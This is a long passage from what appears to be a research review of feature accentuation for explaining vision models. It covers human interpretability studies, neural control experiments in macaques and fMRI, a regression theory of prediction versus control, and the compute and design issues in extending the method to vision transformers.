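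The study therefore provides weak evidence that accentuation helps people predict unusual responses. Testing more units would help resolve this more than testing more people. Researchers could also combine accentuation with the task that Zimmermann and colleagues designed. Participants would see a photograph and its accentuated version, then predict which covered square would lower the response more. This would test the method on the photograph it is meant to explain.

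### Later studies with people

Two more recent studies tested improved synthetic images on people. In Fel's experiment, 174 people chose which of two images would excite a unit more, for units from three networks. They did significantly better with MACO's visualizations than with those made by the older method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Görgün and colleagues report that their images were easier for people to understand than those from earlier methods. Both studies used general pictures of a feature, so they don't show whether altering a particular photograph explains a model's response to it.

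*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a similar prediction task to compare nine networks. It found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made individual units easier for people to understand.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises a problem with tasks that show both strongly and weakly activating reference images. If the weakly activating images all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. To find out how much this matters, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with images that carry little or no information about the feature. If the task measures only understanding of the feature, accuracy should then fall to 50%.

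This objection applies to some of Borowski and colleagues' results, since their participants did better when they also saw weakly activating images. It applies less to Hamblin and colleagues' study, because the explanation was a single strongly activating image and the wrong answer resembled the target. Their control group's accuracy of 50.3% suggests that participants could tell little about which answer was correct from the two answers alone.

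Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants' accuracy varied considerably between units but usually not much between types of reference image. For example, a unit that apparently responded to yellow and black was easy for participants, but they struggled with others whichever type of reference image they saw.

Geirhos and colleagues ran gradient ascent from real photographs and found a possible clue to which units are easy for people to understand. For each of 84 units, they started from the 20 photographs that excited it most and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. People tended to understand a unit better if its gradient turned less during the first few steps, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and human accuracy. The relationship weakened when the researchers included later steps, and the straightness of the whole path showed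 no relationship with accuracy. They call this very preliminary evidence. If it holds up, accentuation may work best for features whose activation can be raised by small changes in a steady direction, and researchers could use the first few gradients to identify features that are likely to be hard to explain.

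## Tests on neurons in the visual cortex and on human perception

Brain recordings provide an outside check on feature accentuation. Accentuation raises a network's response by design, so the rise alone is not evidence that the picture shows anything important. But researchers can also use a network as a model of the brain to predict how strongly a neuron will fire when an animal sees the accentuated picture. They can then show the animal the picture and measure the neuron's response.

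### Encoding models

These predictions come from an encoding model, a regression like the one that Lappe and colleagues fitted to macaque neurons. Researchers show a person or animal several hundred photographs and record the responses of a neuron, or of a voxel, which is a small block of tissue in a brain scan. They run the same photographs through a trained network, keep the network's weights fixed, and look for a list of numbers w that gives

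predicted response = f_ℓ(x) · w + b

The constant b sets the baseline. The rest is the feature response f_v(x) with v replaced by w, which neuroscientists call the encoding axis. A program that can accentuate a class logit can therefore accentuate a neuron's predicted response in the same way.

Finding w is difficult because a layer often has more activations than there are photographs. With 4,096 activations and 500 photographs, countless lists of weights can usually reproduce the measured responses exactly. Ridge regression, a common remedy, chooses the list that minimizes

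Σᵢ (rᵢ − f_ℓ(xᵢ) · w)² + α‖w‖²

where rᵢ is the measured response to photograph i, minus the baseline, and α determines how much large weights count against a solution. The result depends on this penalty as well as on the brain.

The procedure works well even for networks that have little in common. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* that hundreds of models predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. Testing these models on additional natural photographs is therefore unlikely to show which of them are right about what the neurons respond to.

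### Face and scene regions in human brain scans

*Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation* (Prince, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to encoding models of the human brain. The study used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. These scans track changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The study examined one region that responds strongly to faces, the FFA, and two that respond to scenes, the PPA and the RSC.

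For each of two people, they used 500 photographs to fit encoding models from a late layer of AlexNet to the voxels in these regions. They then averaged the weights over each region's voxels to get one encoding axis per region. When they accentuated a photograph of several people in a room along the FFA axis, the faces became highly exaggerated and the background hardly changed. Along the PPA axis, the people disappeared and the walls and other straight-edged structures became more prominent.

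They also altered 50 photographs to raise or lower the first person's predicted activity, then tested the altered photographs on the second person's encoding models. The second person's predicted activity consistently rose and fell as intended. Nobody viewed the altered photographs in a scanner, so their effect on actual brain activity wasn't measured.

Prince and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement is relatively unsurprising, because the two people's FFA axes are correlated. The agreement also deserves less weight because both people's encoding models used the same AlexNet, so a faint pattern that distorts AlexNet's responses could raise both predictions without affecting either brain.

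The researchers also tried to raise activity in the PPA while lowering it in the RSC, by accentuating the difference between the two axes. This worked on average in the second person's encoding models, but the effect was relatively small. A small effect is likely when the two axes are similar, and in the first person their correlation was 0.92. If we treat this as the cosine of the angle between two directions of length 1, their difference has a length of √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4. A step of length 1 along the difference then raises the PPA response by only (1 − 0.92) / 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 1 for a step along the PPA axis.

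A later experiment did put people in a scanner, but with a different method. Researchers presenting in the conference session *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* tested BrainDiVE, which uses an encoding model to guide a diffusion model. Its images strongly activated the targeted brain regions in 12 new participants. So an encoding model can help design images that activate chosen regions of the human brain. But the diffusion model supplied much of the realism, and the result doesn't show that gradient ascent from a photograph would do as well without one.

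### Face patches in two macaques

The first real test of accentuated photographs on neurons was a 2025 experiment in which Prince and colleagues recorded from the face patches of two macaques. Face patches are areas where many neurons respond strongly to faces. They are part of the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last main stage of the pathway for recognizing objects.

They compared two versions of the ResNet-50 classifier, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. For each recording site, they used each version to build an encoding model, which they fitted to the site's responses to 800 natural photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

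The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites and ten seed images. From each seed image, they made a series of 11 pictures with different predicted responses, some below the response to the original and some above it. That comes to 110 pictures for each site and each model. The monkey saw the pictures the next day, and the researchers correlated the intended levels with the measured firing. The table gives the mean correlation over the five sites, with the standard deviation between sites in brackets:

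| Animal | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second monkey | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

A correlation of 0.855 means the intended level accounts for about 73% of the variation in firing, and 0.470 means about 22%. The gap between the models was large compared with the differences between sites and about the same size in both animals.

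Using a series of levels made this a stricter test than comparing an original with one extreme picture, because the firing also had to follow the prediction at the intermediate levels. Geirhos and colleagues had shown that extreme images don't establish what happens at those levels. The series also included pictures meant to suppress the response, which tested whether weakening a detail lowers the firing.

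Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, describe the same comparison and report that the robust model enhanced connected contours, such as face-like curves, while the standard model mostly altered textures, such as fur. This may explain why the models differed, but the descriptions come from looking at the images, and the researchers didn't vary contour and texture separately to see which one drove the neurons.

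The standard model's results are still encouraging for accentuation. Its correlations were well above zero in both animals, even though it lacked the more meaningful gradients that adversarial training gives a robust model. At least some of the changes it produced must have affected something the neurons respond to, which a purely adversarial pattern, specific to one network, would not be expected to do.

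### Images on which the models disagree

The researchers also made "controversial" images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that the neurons fired more in response to images that raised the robust model's prediction and lowered the standard model's, and less in response to images that did the opposite.

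To see why this is informative, suppose that both models respond to a shared feature s, while the robust model also uses r and the standard model also uses u. Their predictions are then

robust = s + r and standard = s + u

The difference between them is r − u, because the shared feature, s, cancels out. Raising the difference strengthens r and weakens u, while s can stay the same. If the neuron fires more, r must matter more to its response than u does. This simple model also explains how both networks can predict responses to natural photographs well, since s might account for most of the variation among those photographs.

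Wang similarly concludes that the predictive features unique to the robust model match the brain better and that those unique to the standard model are more often spurious. He reports fitting the encoding models with both ridge regression and lasso regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero. All the models predicted responses to natural photographs with similar accuracy.

### Five macaques and ten networks

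Two versions of one network are too few to show that adversarial training is what matters. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) describes a larger experiment with five macaques and encoding models built on ten pre-trained networks. The recordings came from anterior IT and two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4. The networks included AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, so the comparison also bears on whether accentuation works beyond older classifiers.

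The monkeys saw about 1,000 natural photographs. The researchers then fitted the encoding models overnight and selected the layer that best predicted each recording channel. For the most reliable channels, each model produced pictures at 11 levels from ten seed images. Most models other than AlexNet had similar accuracy on natural photographs, but their accentuated pictures differed substantially.

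Adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently produced pictures that changed neurons' firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 for certain channels. These models altered the shapes in the images, while the others altered textures. The advantage of robust training therefore doesn't seem limited to ResNet-50. But the published summary gives no average for each network, and "certain channels" could mean a small minority of those tested.

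All of these macaque results come from conference abstracts. Several appear to describe the same recordings, so they shouldn't count as separate replications. The group followed them with a full paper in 2026. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite that paper as showing that adversarially trained models give stronger neural control than non-robust ones, which agrees with the abstracts.

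### Why good prediction doesn't guarantee control

Two models can predict a neuron's responses equally well even when only one of them can control the neuron. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain this with a simplified linear model in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Prediction uses the model's weights only to score existing photographs, while control changes an image in the direction of the weights and can therefore create combinations of features that natural photographs never contain.

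Take a neuron whose response depends on two features with true weights (1, 0), so it ignores the second feature. Across natural photographs, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of only 0.01. Suppose the regression learns the weights (1, 0.5) by mistake. If the features are uncorrelated, the error adds

0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025

to the variance of the predictions. This is a quarter of one percent, and the predictions still have a correlation of about 0.999 with the neuron's noise-free responses. No ordinary test on natural photographs would reveal such a small error.

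But synthesis follows the direction (1, 0.5), which is about 27° from the true direction. The model predicts that a step of length 1 in this direction will raise the response by √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The neuron's response actually rises by 1 / √1.25 ≈ 0.89, or 80% of the prediction.

That loss is modest, but it can be much greater for a feature that varies less. If the second feature has a variance of 0.0001 and a learned weight of 5, the error again adds only 0.0025 to the variance of the predictions:

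| Variance of second feature | Learned weights | Turn from true direction | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1, 0.5) | 27° | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.0001 | (1, 5) | 79° | 5.10 | 0.20 |

In both cases, the weights look equally good on natural photographs. In the second, almost all of the change goes into something the neuron doesn't respond to.

Errors like this are expected because the photographs contain little information about features that barely vary. In an ordinary regression on N photographs with uncorrelated features, the typical error in a weight is σ / √(N × variance), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the responses. With 800 photographs and σ = 1, the typical error is about 0.035 for a feature with a variance of 1, 0.35 for a variance of 0.01, and 3.5 for a variance of 0.0001. Wang and colleagues use random matrix theory to work out how the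 number of photographs, the number of features and the noise determine which weights are most likely to be wrong.

In natural images, fine detail contributes much less variance than coarse structure. This fits what Wang and colleagues also found in the full macaque study, where the models that were bad at controlling neurons tended to make high-frequency changes, which had less effect.

The theory also explains why some models whose own images failed to drive neurons could still predict which images from other models would do so. In the example, a good model moves the image along (1, 0). The poor model with weights (1, 5) correctly predicts a rise of 1 for that image, because its wrong weight, the 5, applies to the second feature, which hasn't changed.

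Ridge regression complicates this explanation because it shrinks the weights of features that vary little, which are the features where the largest errors should occur. With 800 photographs and α = 8, it would keep 99% of the weight on a feature with a variance of 1, 50% if the variance were 0.01 and 1% if it were 0.0001. A well-chosen penalty therefore makes the extreme row of the table unlikely, at least if the features are a layer's own activations.

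Even a perfect encoding axis wouldn't guarantee control, because gradient ascent changes pixels, and the network determines how those changes move the activations along the axis. In an ordinary network, a faint pattern may move the activations in the right direction even though it wouldn't affect the brain. The linear theory treats the image features and the regression together and doesn't separate their contributions to the failure. The two ResNet-50s were compared using the same fitting procedure, so the difference must come from the networks, whether in their activations or in how they compute them.

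Correlation is a limited measure of control because it shows how closely the firing follows the intended levels, but not whether the firing changes by the intended amount. If the intended levels have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a neuron that follows the prediction fully has a correlation of 2 / √5 ≈ 0.89 with the intended levels. If its response changes by only 80% of the predicted amount, the correlation is still 0.85. Under these assumptions, the 27° error would hardly be noticeable in the macaque results, and a correlation of 0.47 would require a turn of nearly 60°.

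### What a failure counts against

Accentuated pictures may fail to drive a neuron because the encoding model is a poor model of that neuron, even if the pictures accurately show what the encoding model uses. Such a result therefore doesn't by itself show that accentuation has failed as an explanation.

Suppose the standard ResNet-50's encoding model predicts stronger firing for an image with more fur, but when accentuation adds fur, the neuron doesn't respond. The accentuated image correctly shows what raises the model's prediction, and testing it has revealed that the prediction is wrong. It might still be an excellent explanation of why the network predicted a strong response to the original photograph. Prince and colleagues took a similar view in their fMRI work, writing that a failure in the scanner would strongly refute the encoding setup and show the need for better models.

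This reading doesn't necessarily explain every failure. Gradient ascent could also have raised the model's prediction in a way that no natural photograph does, and then the picture would be a poor guide to both the neuron and the model's normal behaviour. The recordings alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because the neuron doesn't respond in either case.

A researcher could tell the two explanations apart with natural photographs that differ mainly in how much fur they show. If the encoding model's predictions rise with the amount of fur but the neuron's firing doesn't, the model uses fur and the neuron doesn't. If neither rises, the accentuated picture has misrepresented the model.

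When the robust model's pictures do drive a neuron, they show that the model and the neuron are both sensitive to the change. But the optimizer may have added the detail that drives the neuron, as with the school bus on the iguana. The pictures made to suppress the firing are therefore better evidence of what the neuron responded to in the original photograph.

### Invisible changes in models and in brains

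McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, looked for the weakness behind these failures without recording any new brain responses. They fitted encoding models from 14 pre-trained networks, and from robust versions of ResNet-50, to fMRI responses in regions selective for faces, bodies and scenes. They then searched for the small change δ to an image that moved the predicted response most:

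sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |predicted(x + δ) − predicted(x)|

A pilot experiment suggested that people couldn't detect changes of the size used in most of the tests. These changes often altered the standard models' predictions drastically. For one photograph of a face, the change moved the predicted response of the FFA far outside its normal range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had little or no effect. The robust models' predictions were much more stable, though both kinds of model predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well.

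A change that strongly affected one standard encoding model often had little effect on another. Changes made with robust models transferred better and looked more meaningful. This agrees with the macaque results, because a change that doesn't transfer to another network is unlikely to be something the brain responds to.

McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that a good brain model should ignore changes that people can't see, but they acknowledge that the effect of such targeted patterns on real voxels is unknown. Some neurons are sensitive to subtle changes. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) altered photographs to raise the activity of chosen sites in macaque IT without affecting neighbouring sites. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible.

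Their experiments took two days, like those of Prince and colleagues. On the first day they recorded responses to natural photographs, usually at about ten sites. Overnight they used an encoding model to design changes to new photographs. The objective rewarded activity in the intended direction and limited unintended changes at the other sites, whereas the objective in feature accentuation does not limit changes in other features.

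In one example with seven sites and 50 photographs, activity at three targeted sites rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard units, which are based on each site's normal variation. The first site fired between 54 and 294 times per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The other sites changed little. When the researchers targeted combinations of sites instead, activity typically moved 2.7 units in the intended direction, with unintended changes of about 1.1 units for individual images.

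The encoding model was fairly good at ranking how easily activity would move in different directions, but it generally predicted larger effects than the researchers measured. A slightly wrong encoding axis would produce the same results, as the example with the 27° turn shows. The model also predicted that no single pattern would work when added to every photograph, so the changes had to depend on the starting image.

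These results make it risky to dismiss an encoding model just because a subtle change to an image alters its prediction. McNeal and Ratan Murty describe this work as using robust models to design *perceptible* changes, so the two groups may disagree about how visible the changes were. Individual sites in IT may also respond to patterns that average out across the many neurons in a voxel. Showing the same altered photographs to people in a scanner would answer part of the question.

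To explain a neuron's response, an accentuation must change the image in ways people can see, as well as control the neuron strongly. The robust ResNet-50's accentuations are more useful as explanations because the researchers could see and describe the contours that changed.

### From neurons to perception

If changes designed with robust models affect neurons late in the visual pathway, they might also affect what people perceive. Reznik and colleagues cite evidence for this, including a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which the effects of images optimized with adversarially trained networks carried over to human behaviour. This supports using such networks to make changes that people can recognize.

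Studies of hearing provide similar evidence. Feather and colleagues synthesized sounds that produced nearly the same activations in auditory networks as real sounds did, as they had done with images. People generally recognized the synthesized sounds better when the network had received adversarial training, but not when it had been trained on randomly disturbed inputs. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, designed sounds that make the predictions of a standard and a robust network less alike, and measured brain responses to them with fMRI. The robust network predicted these responses substantially better than the standard one in every region of the auditory cortex they tested. The difference had not appeared at all with natural sounds, just as the difference between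 the two ResNet-50s had not appeared with natural photographs.

But a robust network can still classify images very differently from people. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair, they searched the inputs of an image generator for "controversial" images, which one classifier confidently assigned to one class and the other to a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

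On images designed to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched each participant's choice between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time, so people mostly agreed about what they saw.

The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. The two classifiers always chose opposite labels, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other, and the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. The experiment does show that none of the four did noticeably better than the rest. If one had come much closer to human perception, we might expect it to have done so.

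A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A change that makes a robust classifier label an image a lion will therefore often, but not always, look like a lion to people too.

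## How far the method extends to large classifiers and vision transformers

Most of the evidence that feature accentuation can explain a classifier comes from InceptionV1. Wang's experiments with macaques used accentuated images from vision transformers, but they tested whether the images could control neurons, not whether the images explained the transformers' own classifications.

To extend to large modern models, the method has to work on deeper networks and on transformers, whose early layers handle an image differently. Each picture has to take little compute to make, since a researcher may want to study thousands of features in many photographs. The settings should also carry over from one model to the next, because tuning them by eye is slow.

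### The networks tested

*Feature Accentuation* used InceptionV1 for both its path similarity test and its human study. It also shows a few photographs accentuated towards class logits in AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18. These examples suggest that the method works on more than one network, but the paper doesn't compare the networks quantitatively, and none of them is a transformer.

Most of the settings transferred. With the distance measured about a quarter of the way through each of these networks, only λ needed a separate search, which can be automated. But all five networks are convolutional, and none has more than 22 layers with weights.

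Here are their approximate sizes beside those of three transformers:

| Network | Parameters | Accentuations in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.2 million | Examples |
| InceptionV1 | 7 million | Examples and main experiments |
| ResNet18 | 12 million | Examples |
| AlexNet | 61 million | Examples |
| VGG11 | 133 million | Examples and a test of λ |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | None |
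| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | None |
| Largest DINOv3 | 7 billion | None |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to visualize. VGG11 has more parameters than ViT-B/16, but about 103 million of them are in a single fully connected layer near its end. The method's success on VGG11 is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from across the whole image in every block.

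### The cost of a picture

The published settings use 100 steps with 16 crops each, so the network processes 1,600 altered views for one accentuation. The path similarity test used 1,751 photographs at five values of λ, which makes 8,755 accentuations and about 14 million views. Hamblin and colleagues ran their experiments on two consumer graphics cards, both GeForce RTX 2080s.

We can estimate how much computation a larger model needs by counting multiply-adds, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed InceptionV1 to use at most 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image. ViT-L/16 has 24 blocks and represents each patch with 1,024 numbers. Each block has about 12 × 1,024² weights, or about 302 million across all the blocks. The model applies nearly all of them to each of 197 positions (14 × 14 patches and one summary token),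 which takes about 59 billion multiply-adds. Comparing the positions with one another in the attention steps brings the total to about 61 billion, or 41 times the limit for InceptionV1.

Each view also needs a backward pass to calculate the gradient. This takes about as much computation as the forward pass, because the network's weights stay fixed and need no gradients. The method must also run the matching crop of the original photograph as far as the regularization layer, and repeat this at every step because the crops change. If that layer is a quarter of the way through the forward pass, each view takes the equivalent of about 2.25 forward passes.

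For a processor that sustains 10 trillion multiply-adds per second, the estimates are:

| | InceptionV1 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per forward pass | 1.5 billion | 61 billion |
| Multiply-adds per accentuation | 5.4 trillion | 220 trillion |
| Time per accentuation | 0.5 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Time for 8,755 accentuations | 1.3 hours | 54 hours |

Programs often run well below a processor's full speed, especially with small networks, so these times are only rough estimates. If memory is limited, a program can process the 16 crops a few at a time and add up their gradients.

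Other visualization methods take a similar amount of time. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL takes roughly 40 seconds to make a class picture, and MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds. VITAL takes two to three minutes for a neuron inside the network.

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) argues that reconstructing images by gradient descent is too slow for real-time analysis. The same objection applies to using accentuation in an interactive tool for a large transformer. But someone investigating 50 misclassified photographs could generate all the accentuated images in under 20 minutes, so speed isn't a serious obstacle to testing the method on large classifiers.

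### Thousands of features

Time is more of a problem for a full catalogue of a model's features. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders with 49,152 features. Accentuating each one in 20 photographs would produce 983,040 pictures. At 22 seconds each, this would take one processor about 250 days, though many processors could share the work. A person who spent 10 seconds looking at each picture would need more than 2,700 hours.

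However, a particular question may involve only a small fraction of the features. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* selected 495 of them, about 1%, for a defence against typographic attacks, in which text in an image misleads the model. Accentuating those 495 features in 20 photographs each would take about two and a half days of computing and 28 hours of viewing. Accentuation therefore seems better suited to inspecting features that another method has selected than to cataloguing a whole network.

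Some of the features may also be hard to show. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes 6,600 sparse features from all layers of three transformers, which people annotated. Features in the early and late layers were generally easier to interpret than those in the middle, which included abstract ones such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. Accentuation is good at strengthening a texture or an edge already in the photograph. To exaggerate the gap between two objects, it might have to move them, and a penalty on early activations discourages that.

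### Visualizing deep networks from noise

Much of the evidence about deeper models comes from methods that start from noise. These methods have no seed image to explain or stay close to, so they don't test accentuation. But they share parts of its procedure, such as Fourier coefficients and random crops, so their failures may show which parts are likely to need changing.

Fel and colleagues used weighted Fourier coefficients to visualize all 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer. The resulting images had much more high-frequency content than natural photographs, even though the weights are meant to limit it. Adding more random transformations didn't solve the problem. The researchers did not observe it in older networks such as VGG.

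Accentuation may have the same problem, because Hamblin and colleagues recommend the same weighted coefficients. They tested them on VGG11, among other networks, so their successful examples don't show that this weighting would be enough for a transformer. MACO, the alternative they suggest for deeper models, gave noisier accentuations even on InceptionV1.

MACO did improve the pictures grown from noise. Fel and colleagues ran six other classifiers on visualizations of a vision transformer's logits. Depending on the classifier, they assigned the intended class to 48% to 84% of MACO's pictures, compared with 25% to 62% for the weighted Fourier method. For ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, the ranges were 82% to 97% for MACO and 20% to 64% for the weighted Fourier method. A picture that other classifiers recognize is less likely to be an adversarial pattern specific to one network.

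In their experiment with people, however, participants found the vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet50 or VGG16. The older Fourier visualizations didn't help them significantly more than having no visualization. The experiment used units from the output layer, so it doesn't show how well people would understand units deeper inside a transformer.

Görgün and colleagues later obtained much worse results with MACO. They made pictures of every ImageNet class for five networks and checked how often each network assigned its own pictures to the intended class:

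| Network | Weighted Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

In these results, MACO did worst on DenseNet121, which has only about 8 million parameters but 121 layers, and did better on ViT-L/16 than on ResNet50. Its performance therefore didn't decline steadily with model size or differ sharply between convolutional networks and transformers.

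When a different model, CLIP, judged the results, it recognized only 3.9% of MACO's pictures for ViT-L/16 and 7.2% of those for ConvNeXt-base. CLIP therefore missed much of what made those two networks recognize the pictures made for them, and people may miss it too.

The settings also had large effects. When Görgün and colleagues raised MACO's image width from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the accuracy for ResNet50 fell from 29.4% to 2.1%, although they found the larger pictures easier to read. The two groups tested different networks at different image sizes, so we can't easily tell why their results for MACO differ so much. Settings chosen on InceptionV1 may not suit a large model, even if the method does.

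VITAL's own pictures were much easier for CLIP to recognize. CLIP identified between 56.0% and 68.2% of them, depending on the network, compared with 64.8% to 70.6% of real photographs. This is stronger evidence than the accuracies in the table, because VITAL matches activations, which almost guarantees that the same network will recognize the result. For ViT-L/32, VITAL still did not clearly represent some classes, such as scorpion and water snake.

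VITAL shows that gradient-based synthesis can produce recognizable pictures for a large transformer without a separate image generator. But accentuation can't use VITAL's objective unchanged, because it sorts the activations in each channel before comparing them, which discards their positions. An image could match the distribution of activations perfectly even if the whole photograph had been rearranged.

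Accentuation may still work on a model where visualizations grown from noise fail. On InceptionV1, visualizations grown from noise had unnatural activations in most layers, while accentuated photographs did well on the same test. A natural starting image and a penalty on early activations could help in a transformer too. However, DVCE barely changed photographs for Swin, an ordinary transformer, without a robust guide, which gives some reason to expect invisible changes from accentuation as well.

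### Sparse features in a transformer

Choosing what to accentuate is also harder in a transformer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that single neurons in transformers are more likely than those in convolutional networks to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers and 16 non-experts both judged sparse features more interpretable than raw neurons in every layer, which makes sparse features a more natural target for accentuation than single neurons.

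Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, synthesized pictures of such features. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 passes to its final classification step. To visualize a feature, he started from random noise and maximized

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

where φ(x) is the feature's activation and TV(x) measures differences between neighbouring pixels. For one feature, circular shapes emerged from the noise and developed into objects with the texture of a golf ball.

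This objective penalizes large pixel values and rough images, but not distance from a photograph. To turn it into accentuation, one would start from a photograph of a golf ball and penalize distance from that photograph, measured in an earlier layer. The feature needs no adjustment because Flovik's autoencoder computes each feature as a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, so the weights serve as the direction v.

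Flovik also applied his framework to ViT-B/16, but for that model he showed heatmaps and the effects of editing the weights, not synthesized images. When he suppressed the main "church" feature, the transformer's accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, while other classes were largely unaffected. So a sparse autoencoder can find directions that a transformer's classifications depend on, but the result doesn't show whether gradient ascent can turn those directions into useful pictures.

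The method needs adjusting for a common type of autoencoder that keeps only the k largest features at each position and sets the rest to zero. An inactive feature then has a gradient of zero, so gradient ascent cannot increase it. Accentuating the weighted sum from before this cut-off solves the problem, but also allows the optimizer to create a feature that was absent from the photograph, like the school bus on the iguana.

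Flovik's heatmaps would make unreliable masks for hiding changes where the feature was absent, which is the usual precaution. His features can be positive or negative, so he uses the absolute value of each position's contribution. A patch that counts strongly against the feature would therefore look as important as one that counts for it. A mask for accentuation would have to keep the sign and hide the negative patches.

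### Distance on a grid of patches

Distance in an early layer may not work as well in a transformer as it does in InceptionV1. Neighbouring filter positions overlap in a convolutional network, but ViT-B/16 cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Its first layer takes weighted sums of the 768 colour values in each patch to produce 768 activations. No step sets negative values to zero before the first block, so distance at this point is pixel distance with different weights for different patterns.

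Those weights could make the penalty worse than ordinary pixel distance. Suppose the first layer multiplies a uniform change in brightness by 3 and very fine stripes by 0.2. Changing every value in a patch by 0.02 gives a pixel distance of 0.02 × √768 ≈ 0.55, whether the change is uniform or alternates between positive and negative. After the first layer, the distance is about 1.7 for the uniform change and 0.11 for the stripes. The penalty would then strongly favor stripes, which it is meant to discourage.

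Measuring distance later in the network should help, because a quarter of the way through ViT-B/16, at the end of the third of its 12 blocks, attention and other nonlinear steps have already combined information from different patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found features for colours and lines in the early layers and curve detectors for different angles in the second layer of a transformer. Changing an object's outline would therefore change some of these activations, much as it would in a convolutional network.

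But the early features also depend on how the patch grid divides the image. One detector for L-shaped corners responded when a corner was well aligned with the grid, but not when the same corner was split across several patches. A 6-pixel-wide corner placed at random fits entirely within one 16-pixel patch in (11/16)² ≈ 47% of positions. If a crop enlarges the corner to 12 pixels, it fits in only (5/16)² ≈ 10%. The penalty for altering a corner could therefore vary greatly with its position.

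The random crops should reduce this problem. They move the grid relative to the picture at every step, so a change that avoids the penalty in one crop may incur it in another. Applying the same crop to the original photograph also makes the grid cut both images in the same places, so matching the crops may matter even more for a transformer than for InceptionV1.

In a vision transformer, attention lets each patch draw on the whole image from the first block onwards, so a change to the background can alter the activations at the iguana's neck. The penalty still counts this difference, but the location of the difference no longer shows clearly where the image changed. The raw distance may also depend mostly on a few activations if they are much larger than the rest. Rescaling each activation by its normal variation would be a sensible alternative to test.

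Transformers also have noisy gradients, which can be poor predictors of the effect of any change that isn't tiny. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used gradients to find groups of features that account for a classification. Correcting the gradients improved how well these groups reproduced the model's output, raising the score from 74.2% to 94.1% in an ordinary vision transformer and from 52.2% to 82.3% in CLIP.

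A similar correction might help accentuation find more recognizable changes, but each small step would raise the response more slowly, because the ordinary gradient is the direction of fastest increase. Averaging over 16 crops already removes some of the noise, but the results on sparse features don't show whether that would be enough.

Fel and colleagues provide some direct evidence that gradient descent can match activations in a transformer. They synthesized images whose activations in the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer matched those of photographs. Early layers keep more of an image's detail, so matching them may be easier. Measuring distance at a layer about a quarter of the way through a transformer seems a reasonable first choice, but the evidence is too indirect to assume that this will confine changes to the relevant object.

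### What a convincing test would measure

A first check could use the grey and striped images that show the problem with pixel distance. A researcher could run them through each layer of a transformer, shifting the stripes relative to the patch grid, and see at which layer the striped image becomes the most distant from the others. This requires no optimization and would rule out layers where faint patterns still add little distance.

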